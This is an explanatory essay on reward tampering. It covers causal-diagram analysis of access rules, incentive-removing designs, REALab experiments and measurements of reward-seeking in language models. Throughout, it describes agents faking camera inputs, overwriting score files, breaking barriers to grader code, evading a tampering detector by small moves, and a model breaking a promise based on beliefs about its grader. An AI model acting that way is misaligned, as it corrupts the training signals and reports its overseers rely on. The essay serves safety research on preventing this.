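Removing any one arrow breaks a path, so the designer can choose which arrow to remove. The reward has to read the expected outputs, so the designer must stop the agent from changing them. The designer must also stop the reward from reading the chain of thought, because the agent has to write it. The table translates the main access rules into arrows.

| Access rule | Arrow it removes | What it breaks | What else must hold |
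|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can't reach the reward program | $A_t \to \Theta^R_{t+1}$ and $S_t \to \Theta^R_{t+1}$ | $A_1 \to \Theta^R_2 \to R_2$ | Updates to the program don't depend on what the agent does |
| The agent can't reach the sensor | $A_t \to \Theta^O_{t+1}$ | $A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$ | The agent can't alter the sensor's surroundings either |
| The reward reads fewer variables | $X \to R_t$ for each variable $X$ that it stops reading | $A_1 \to X \to R_2$ | $X$ doesn't affect a variable that the reward still reads |
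| The reward program is pure | $\Theta^R_t \to S_{t+1}$ | $A_1 \to \Theta^R_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$ | Nothing else reads the parameters and acts on them |
| The agent can't read the answers | $K \to O$ | The agent's use of $O$ to learn $K$ | The answers aren't available anywhere else |

A smaller read set can help even when nobody can restrict the agent's reach. The system that recommends posts has to show them to people, and posts change opinions, so the arrow from its decision to the user's opinions has to stay. *Agent Incentives* proposes rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. The user's changed opinions then have no path to the reward, so the system no longer has an instrumental goal to influence them. More generally, *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) notes that an agent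 has no instrumental control incentive on a part of the state that doesn't influence its reward.

This works only if the new input is free of the old influence. If the click model learned from people whose opinions earlier posts had already changed, its predictions would include the effect the designer wanted to exclude. *Agent Incentives* suggests training the model to predict the clicks on each post when a user sees only that post.

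Purity removes a less obvious path, because a pure reward program can't move anything. If the reward program that nudges a tower of blocks has a setting for the force, an agent that could change the setting could use the program to move the blocks.

Everitt and colleagues use a stronger condition, privacy, which requires that the reward parameters not directly affect the state by any means. Their proofs about agents designed to have no goal of changing the reward assume privacy and the absence of two other arrows from the diagram. Purity alone doesn't ensure privacy. In their example of a failure, an agent changes its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. The reward program could be pure, but others read it and respond, so the designer would also have to keep its contents from them.

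The second missing arrow limits the read set, since a step's reward may depend on that step's state but not on the reward parameters in force then. The third would run from the intended reward to the state. If it exists, the agent may learn about the world from the user's corrections and might change the reward parameters just to see how the user reacts. Access rules for programs can't remove that arrow, because it concerns how the user's aims relate to the rest of the world.

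### When the reward depends on a sensor

If a reward depends on a sensor, no access rule can remove the path $A \to S \to O \to R$. The agent has to act on the world that the sensor observes, and without this path it would have nothing to learn. An access rule can still protect the sensor's software, its stored readings and the connection to the reward program. If the sensor is a camera, these protections stop the agent from editing an image file, but it can still hold a picture in front of the lens.

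In that case, the camera works as its maker intended and shows whatever is in front of it. Everitt and colleagues therefore define $\Theta^O$ by how the observation relates to the task-relevant features rather than to the whole state of the world. The parameters then include the position of any picture near the lens, and a robot arm whose task is to move objects can also move the picture.

Physical barriers help where permissions can't. A designer could put the camera behind glass to keep it out of the arm's reach, but the arm might still place an object in the line of sight. A second camera at a different angle would make tampering harder, because the agent would have to fake both views. The diagram would still show a tampering path through each camera, since its arrows don't represent how hard tampering is.

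Everitt and colleagues also imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, so it stops driving. If the car triggers the bug by writing to the receiver's memory, removing its write access solves the problem. If it triggers the bug by driving along a certain street, only removing its access to that street would solve it.

A coding grader mostly avoids this problem because the solution file it reads is the work itself. But the problem returns when the task concerns something the file doesn't contain. The Claude Mythos Preview evaluation timed one call to measure the speed of a whole job, and the model could rearrange the job around that call.

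### When an arrow may be left out

Access rules constrain programs, whereas arrows in a causal influence diagram cover every kind of causal influence, including influence through people, hardware and bugs. A designer may therefore leave out an arrow only if the isolation holds in practice, which a blank cell in a permissions table doesn't guarantee.

If a grader imports a submission into its own process, the submitted code can write the score file. The diagram therefore needs an arrow from the agent's action to that file, which a diagram copied from the permissions table would omit. Influence through people is even easier to overlook. If an engineer relaxes a test after reading the agent's complaint that it is unfair, the agent has influenced the reward program without touching any of its files. The diagram needs an arrow for this influence even if the complaint is justified.

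When the isolation might fail, the designer can add it to the diagram as a variable. Let $B$ be the state of the barrier between the agent and the reward program. The agent may be able to damage the barrier at the first step and use the gap later:

$$A_1 \to B_2 \to \Theta^R_3 \to R_3$$

The barrier now lies on a directed path to the reward, so breaking it can be an instrumental goal. *Agent Incentives* acknowledges that causal diagrams handle poorly those causal relationships that change over time. Breaking the barrier causes such a change, because the agent's later actions can affect the reward parameters only if the barrier has failed. A cautious diagram includes every arrow that might come into existence.

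That caution makes the diagram less useful, because hardly any barrier is certain to hold. Suppose an agent has 100 steps and can earn 1 per step honestly. It could instead spend the first 10 steps, without reward, trying to break the barrier. If it succeeds, it earns 3 per step for the remaining 90, and if it fails, it goes back to earning 1. With a probability of success $p$, trying pays if

$$90(1 + 2p) > 100$$

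or $p > 5.6\%$. A barrier that fails one time in a thousand would give this agent no reason to attack it, although the path is still there. If trying cost nothing, any chance of success would be enough. An estimate of this kind depends on the agent's abilities, whereas a proof from a missing arrow holds for any agent, however capable, provided the arrow really is missing.

It is hard to show that an arrow is missing. Kaddour and colleagues point out that causal assumptions are often impossible to test with the available data, and sometimes with any data. As with tests of the read set, a thousand attempts that leave the reward parameters unchanged don't prove that the arrow is missing, especially if a later model will be better at finding a way to change them. *Agent Incentives* is somewhat more optimistic, because many causal relationships in an AI system follow directly from how its designers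 built it. This holds for the arguments a reward function takes, but much less for everything an agent with a terminal and a network connection could do.

Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolating or encrypting the reward to work indefinitely, since a capable enough agent may find a way around most defences. They therefore look for designs in which the agent's objective leaves out the path through the reward parameters, even if the agent can still change them.

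## Removing the ability to tamper and removing the incentive

Isolation removes an agent's ability to tamper. The alternative is to remove its incentive by changing what the agent optimizes, so that tampering gains it nothing even when it is possible. Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolation will hold against very capable agents, and they prefer to remove the incentive. They argue that if a design gives the agent no instrumental goal to tamper, making the agent more capable doesn't create one.

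In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) see isolation as a computer security problem that careful design can sometimes solve. They expect isolation to be harder when people supply the feedback, because an agent that must interact with its supervisors can influence them.

### Judging plans by the current reward

An ordinary planning agent scores each future state with whatever reward program will be running at that point. A plan that changes the program therefore changes its own score. In current-reward-function optimization, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007 for programs that can rewrite their own code, the agent scores every future state with the program it has now. At step $k$, the sum it tries to maximize changes like this:

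$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta^R_t) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta^R_k)$$

In the grid of rocks and diamonds, an ordinary agent could earn 3 per step by switching the diamond setting to $+1$ and gathering one diamond and two rocks. Under the initial settings ($+1$ for a rock, $-1$ for a diamond), that outcome is worth only $2 - 1 = 1$, while gathering the two rocks alone is worth 2, so an agent scored by the initial settings gains nothing by changing the diamond setting.

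The reward program may still change for other reasons, such as a correction from the user, and the agent then works towards something else. For example, it might push rocks into the goal area and later push them out to make room for diamonds. How the agent acts depends on whether it plans for such changes.

An agent that anticipates the change predicts that its later actions will follow the new reward and spoil its current plan, so it tries to keep the program as it is. In the grid, it avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that ignores the change plans as if its current reward will guide all its future actions, although the new reward will guide the later ones. It therefore has no reason to change the program or protect it. It takes the direct route past the user, receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

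That success depends partly on where the user stands. The agent has no reason to avoid the user or to seek the user out, so if the user stood in a far corner, the agent would probably gather rocks. An agent that ignores changes to its reward program also won't protect the program from accidents. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between anticipating and ignoring changes depends on whether that protection matters more than letting the user make corrections. Designers may make this choice without noticing when they pick a learning method. Earlier analyses suggest that some versions of SARSA, which takes the agent's actual later behaviour into account, anticipate changes, while Q-learning, which assumes the best later action, ignores them.

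### Learning the reward from the user

An agent that ignores changes can't prepare for a correction it has good reason to expect. Everitt and colleagues describe two designs for agents that plan for corrections without trying to control them.

In direct learning, the agent's objective is the intended reward, which it treats as unknown. Anything the user says or does is evidence about that reward. Suppose the agent thinks the user is equally likely to want diamonds or rocks, and knows that the user names the right one 90% of the time. If the user says "diamonds", the agent becomes 90% confident that the user wants diamonds. If the agent writes that message itself, it learns nothing about what the user wants, and its confidence stays at 50%. The agent therefore gains from asking the user but not from forging the answer. In the grid, this agent visits the user as soon as it can.

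The weak point is the 90% figure, which the designer has to supply because the agent never observes the intended reward and so can't learn from experience how the user's statements relate to it. The agent may believe a corrupted message if the designer forgets that messages can be corrupted, and it may dismiss a genuine correction if the designer underestimates how reliable the user is.

A counterfactual reward avoids this problem. The agent maximizes the reward from the program that would have existed if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy. In the grid, the harmless policy is to walk to the user and stay there, and the program would then reward diamonds. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict this and gather diamonds. But it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the harmless policy. If a user tells a robot to stop scratching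 the floor, the robot could ignore this because it would not have scratched the floor if it had stood still.

Both designs leave the agent with an incentive to gather information. This is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues mention that an agent might forcefully interrogate its user. Both designs can also require a lot of computation. As a fallback, a designer can make the agent ignore changes to the learning process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can then switch the learning off and leave the agent with its current reward.

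### Rewards that read the history or the agent's beliefs

These designs address reward-function tampering but not reward-input tampering. An agent can leave the reward program unchanged and still earn reward by putting fake diamonds in the camera's view.

A history-based reward reads every action and observation so far, so it can identify the deterministic policy the agent has been following. In the camera grid, it could reward only an agent that steps up, steps right and then stops. An agent that went to collect fake diamonds would get nothing. Everitt and colleagues claim that such a reward exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task. But a designer who could write this reward could program the policy directly. A practical version would have to recognise success by any legitimate route, which is much harder. It also can't penalise an agent that has already replaced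 it, so it has to be combined with one of the designs above.

This solution conflicts with limiting the reward to a short list of readable variables, because the reward has to read everything the agent has done. For a language model, that history could include the chain of thought, which AI companies have good reason to keep from their graders. The reward could instead read the agent's commands and their results but not its reasoning, as a compromise.

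Bill Hibbard (2012) proposed belief-based rewards, which read what the agent believes about the world instead of what its camera shows. An agent that has taped a picture of a diamond to its lens needs to know that the diamond is fake to predict what it will see next. If the reward program can read that belief, it gives no reward for the picture.

Reading an agent's beliefs correctly is difficult because their format can change. One version of the agent's predictive model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as $(0.9, 0.1)$, and a later version might represent the same belief as $(0.1, 0.9)$. A reward based on the first number would then encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed. An agent that anticipates this may try to preserve its predictive model, but one that ignores such changes has no goal of influencing the model.

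The agent could also enter belief states that the reward program misinterprets. Grading a chain of thought has a similar problem, because training can change how the reasoning looks without changing what the agent does. Everitt and colleagues leave open whether designers can reward transparent beliefs.

### Privacy is an access restriction

The claims for these designs depend on up to three assumptions, each corresponding to an arrow that Everitt and colleagues leave out of their diagram. The reward program is private if its settings don't directly affect the world, uninformative if the intended reward carries no information about how the world will change, and state-based if each step's reward doesn't depend on the settings at that step. Direct learning has no separate reward program, so the assumptions apply to the data the user provides.

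| Design | Assumptions | Instrumental goal that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Current reward, anticipating changes | Private, uninformative, state-based | Preserve the reward program |
| Current reward, ignoring changes | Private, state-based | None concerning the reward program |
| Direct learning | Private, uninformative, state-based | Make the user's data more informative about the intended reward |
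| Counterfactual reward | Private, uninformative, state-based | Make the reward program more informative about its counterfactual version |
| Belief-based reward, anticipating changes | Fixed reward program, private predictive model | Preserve the predictive model |
| Belief-based reward, ignoring changes | Fixed reward program, private predictive model | None concerning the predictive model |

Suppose privacy fails. An agent's current program pays 1 for each diamond in the goal area and nothing for rocks, and the agent can deliver one diamond. A second robot can read the program, and it will contribute two more diamonds if the program also pays for rocks. By changing the program, the agent gets three diamonds instead of one. Its current reward program values that at 3 per step instead of 1, so the agent has a reason to tamper even though it judges its plans by the current reward:

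$$A_1 \to \Theta^R_2 \to S_3 \to R(S_3;\Theta^R_1)$$

To prevent this, the reward program must be pure, and nobody else can be allowed to read and react to it. Both conditions restrict access, so the proofs by Everitt and colleagues partly depend on least authority, even though they offer these designs as an alternative to isolation.

Isolation prevents the agent's actions from affecting the reward program, whereas privacy prevents the reward program from affecting the rest of the world. A design that relies on privacy, unlike one that relies on isolation, can therefore tolerate an agent that manages to edit its reward program.

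Privacy may be hard to achieve in an AI company. Engineers watch the rewards during training and make changes when they look odd. Even if nobody reads the code, a change to the reward program shows up in the scores, and people respond. Everitt and colleagues accept that their assumptions often won't fully hold and recommend judging each case separately.

### Decoupled approval and its test in REALab

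Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, proposed a change to the training algorithm instead. The agent learns from approval, a supervisor's rating of an action that already takes the long-term consequences into account. In each state, it draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one of them and asks the supervisor to rate the other. Training then adjusts only the probability of the rated action, $k$:

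$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\tilde d\,g_k$$

Here $\Delta\theta$ is the change to the agent's network weights, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $g_k$ is the direction of change that makes action $k$ more likely. $\tilde d$ is the rating the agent receives, which tampering may have corrupted.

Suppose the agent works or tampers with equal probability. The supervisor rates working at 1 and tampering at 0, but carrying out the tampering adds 10 to the next rating. The table shows the average rating each action receives.

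| | Rating for working | Rating for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asks about the action it takes | 1 | 10 |
| The agent asks about a separate action | 6 | 5 |

In the second row, each rating contains an extra 5 on average, because the agent tampers half the time whichever action it asks about. Working stays ahead by 1. In general, a constant added to every rating has no effect on the expected update:

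$$\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}[g_k] = 0$$

where $c_{s'}$ is the amount that tampering adds in the resulting state.

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every rating, and Uesato and colleagues say that many realistic kinds of tampering don't. If the agent could rewrite the rating program to return 10 for tampering and 0 for working, tampering would average 5 and working 0.5, so decoupling would reinforce the tampering. Decoupling therefore needs another access restriction, which stops the agent from corrupting anything that responds to which action is being rated.

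They tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world built to make tampering possible. An agent walks around collecting apples and receives feedback as the distance between two blocks on the floor. It can push or carry the blocks. Small apples are worth 1, and a large one behind a locked door is worth 10. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback was ever off by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average value of apples |
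|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Feedback that the agent couldn't corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

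The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% rate is probably about how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched this rate, but most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning appeared without decoupling. Agents that learn from approval maximize each rating separately and don't plan ahead, so they didn't go looking for the blocks and tampered only when the blocks were close to the apples they were collecting.

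The tampering detector caught all the tampering by a separately trained agent. But an agent trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered in 46% of episodes without being detected. Decoupled approval didn't need the supervisor to recognise tampering.

The test was easier than most real uses would be. The approval came from a network trained with access to the true rewards, so the supervisor already knew the value of every action. Most results average only two training runs. Kumar and colleagues also found that agents could complete the tasks without noticing the blocks, and that they never discovered tampering when the blocks were too far from the apples. They regard failure in REALab as a serious warning, but they consider a pass incomplete evidence.

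By 2026, the safeguards that Reflection and METR described for language-model agents were mostly isolation and checks for hacks. Decoupled approval is awkward for coding tasks because a grader can't run tests on a program the agent has only proposed. If the agent writes two programs and the grader runs one where the other can't affect it, the grader is already relying on isolation.

### Leaving chosen routes out of the objective

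In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt showed that several of these designs are versions of one idea. They single out the delicate parts of the state, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. The agent then optimizes only the effects of its actions that don't pass through those parts. If $Z$ is the delicate state, $a$ an action and $\bar a$ a default action, the agent maximizes the expected value of

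$$U(a,\ Z_{\bar a})$$

which is the total reward if the agent takes $a$ but $Z$ develops as it would have under $\bar a$.

In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way would earn 10, but a person is standing in the path, and the agent could push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. When the person's position is the delicate state, the agent calculates its reward as if the person will stay on the path. The short way then looks worthless, so the agent takes the long way. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way.

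In reward tampering, the reward program is the delicate state, meaning the part of the state that the agent should have no incentive to influence. Current-reward-function optimization holds the program fixed, while a counterfactual reward lets it develop as it would under the harmless policy. Decoupled approval uses a second action drawn from the agent's own policy as the default.

Removing the incentive is enough only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that actions with some other purpose are unlikely to damage it. In a simulated recommendation system, path-specific objectives slowed the change in users' preferences but didn't stop it. The simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their preferences. The paper argues that the earlier designs also depend on stability, although nobody had acknowledged this.

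The paper compares this with protection against deleting a software project. Requiring users to type the project's name in the delete command prevents accidents but not sabotage, while a secret password prevents both. Path-specific objectives suit systems with the first kind of protection. The paper suggests that stability may be reasonable to assume for reward programs because designers can isolate them, so the incentive design again relies on access restrictions.

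The objective is also hard to calculate. Over more than one step, designers generally can't tell from experiments alone how much of an action's effect passes through $Z$, so they need a simulator or further assumptions.

### Does the agent plan for reward?

Most of these results are about an agent that predicts how much reward each policy would earn and picks the best one. Everitt and colleagues, for example, write their standard agent as a loop over all possible policies. Developers don't usually train language models to do this. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO only make high-scoring attempts more likely, which doesn't require the network to represent reward.

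Alex Turner's 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward shapes an agent's behaviour without necessarily becoming its goal. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward when it must choose between reward and completing the task. An agent rewarded for fixing code may have learned to fix code rather than to seek reward. If it never tampered during training, nothing reinforced tampering, however much reward tampering would have brought. On this view, a path in a causal influence diagram shows an opportunity that the trained agent may never consider.

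Turner later added a note that the essay covers policy-gradient methods that don't learn a world model for planning. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments to settle the matter.

Uesato and colleagues support part of Turner's position, that the reward alone doesn't determine what an agent ends up optimizing. Their Q-learning version of decoupled approval includes a correction for how often the agent asks about each action. They found a case in which, without this correction, the algorithm learned to tamper even though the feedback function was the same. In REALab, leaving out the correction raised the tampering rate from 12% to 19%.

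The dispute affects how a designer could use current-reward-function optimization. With a planning agent, the designer changes how the agent evaluates its plans. With policy gradients, there may be no such evaluation to change, so the training software has to score each attempt with a copy of the reward program saved before the attempt began. If the agent can edit that copy, training reinforces the edit, so a design meant to remove the incentive to tamper ends up depending on isolating the copy from the agent.

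### Measuring reward-seeking

Researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research have since measured how far a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about its grader. Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), defines reward-seeking as acting on what the model believes the grader rewards. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

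Reading a model's reasoning isn't a reliable way to measure this. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), notes that a model can act on beliefs about its grader without stating them. The researchers instead changed the beliefs by training two copies of the same model on invented articles, textbooks and papers. In one copy's documents, graders prefer list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while users prefer ordinary for-loops. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed.

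If the model were merely writing more of whatever it had read about, the two copies would behave alike, since both sets of documents discuss both styles. The measure is the difference between the copies:

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants the opposite})$$

where $\text{rate}_f$ is how often the model uses style $f$, and the other authority always wants the opposite of what the grader wants. If one copy used list comprehensions 70% of the time and the other 30%, the gap would be 40 points in the grader's favour.

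Højmark and colleagues applied this to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. The gaps stayed small when they set users, developers and a fictional EU regulation against each other. Tests of honesty showed the same pattern. In one, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then found it needed the tool to finish the task. Whether a late version of the model kept its promise depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. An early version was much less sensitive to that belief.

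The method was tested on models whose tendencies were already known. Redwood Research had trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to hack its rewards. The trained model's grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The gap changed much less in a second hacking model, which fitted Redwood's impression that this model had learned hacking less thoroughly.

These results count against the strongest reading of Turner's essay, because at least one large training run made a model more responsive to what it thought would earn reward. They don't show that the model reliably prefers reward to finishing its tasks, and they don't measure whether it would edit a reward program. A model can hack without seeking reward, for example by following a learned habit of marking hard tests to be skipped. The main result comes from a single training run, and the model's beliefs about what earns reward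 came from invented documents.

### Why access matters on either view

If an agent does plan for reward, access restrictions make tampering less likely to succeed. If it doesn't, they still determine what training can reinforce. Suppose an agent without any interest in its grader has a 1 in 10,000 chance per attempt of overwriting the score file by accident. Over 50,000 attempts, the chance that this happens at least once is

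$$1 - 0.9999^{50{,}000} \approx 99.3\%$$

An attempt that gets full marks this way becomes more likely, whatever the agent was trying to do. In REALab, some of the blocks were too far away for agents to stumble on, and those agents didn't learn to tamper. Kumar and colleagues add that distance depends on what a single action can do. A robot that chooses one small movement at a time may need a long and unlikely sequence to reach its reward program, but an agent that issues high-level instructions may need only one. Agents that type terminal commands are closer to the second case.

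If training has already reinforced tampering, removing the incentive may not be enough, because the learned behavior can persist without it. Isolating the agent may not be enough either, because an agent that seeks reward may look for gaps in its isolation that random exploration would never find.

### Which approach scales

The case against relying on isolation has become stronger since Everitt and colleagues made it, most clearly when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Kumar and colleagues predicted that more capable agents would find tampering easier and would more readily see its value. Isolation has to block every method of tampering the agent can find, including methods the designer hasn't thought of. A proof that the agent gains nothing from tampering covers those methods too.

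But such a proof covers only the objective in the model. Everitt and colleagues set aside the possibility that training produces a network with goals of its own, and they leave practical algorithms for their designs to later work. The assumptions also get harder to satisfy as agents become more capable. More people and programs may read and react to the reward program, which weakens privacy, and an agent that can affect more of the world can do more accidental damage, which weakens stability. A designer who doubts that a barrier will hold has reason to doubt these assumptions too.

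Isolation is also much easier to implement now. A team can move a grader to another machine without changing how the agent learns, then measure the effect, as Thaman did for his safeguards. No comparable result exists for changing a large language model's objective, and the best experimental evidence for that approach still comes from a simulated agent that collects apples.

A design that removes the incentive to tamper needs isolation to keep the reward program private, protect a copy for scoring and prevent accidents. It also needs a reward that measures the task well, because an agent with no reason to tamper can still exploit a weak test.

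An incentive design, in turn, reduces how much a barrier has to withstand. In the earlier example, spending 10 of 100 steps attacking a barrier raised the agent's expected reward if the attack had more than a 5.6% chance of tripling its later reward. An agent that judged its plans by its current reward program would value even a successful attack at no more than 90, compared with 100 for honest work, because the tripled score would come from a different program. It would therefore do better to leave even a weak barrier alone.
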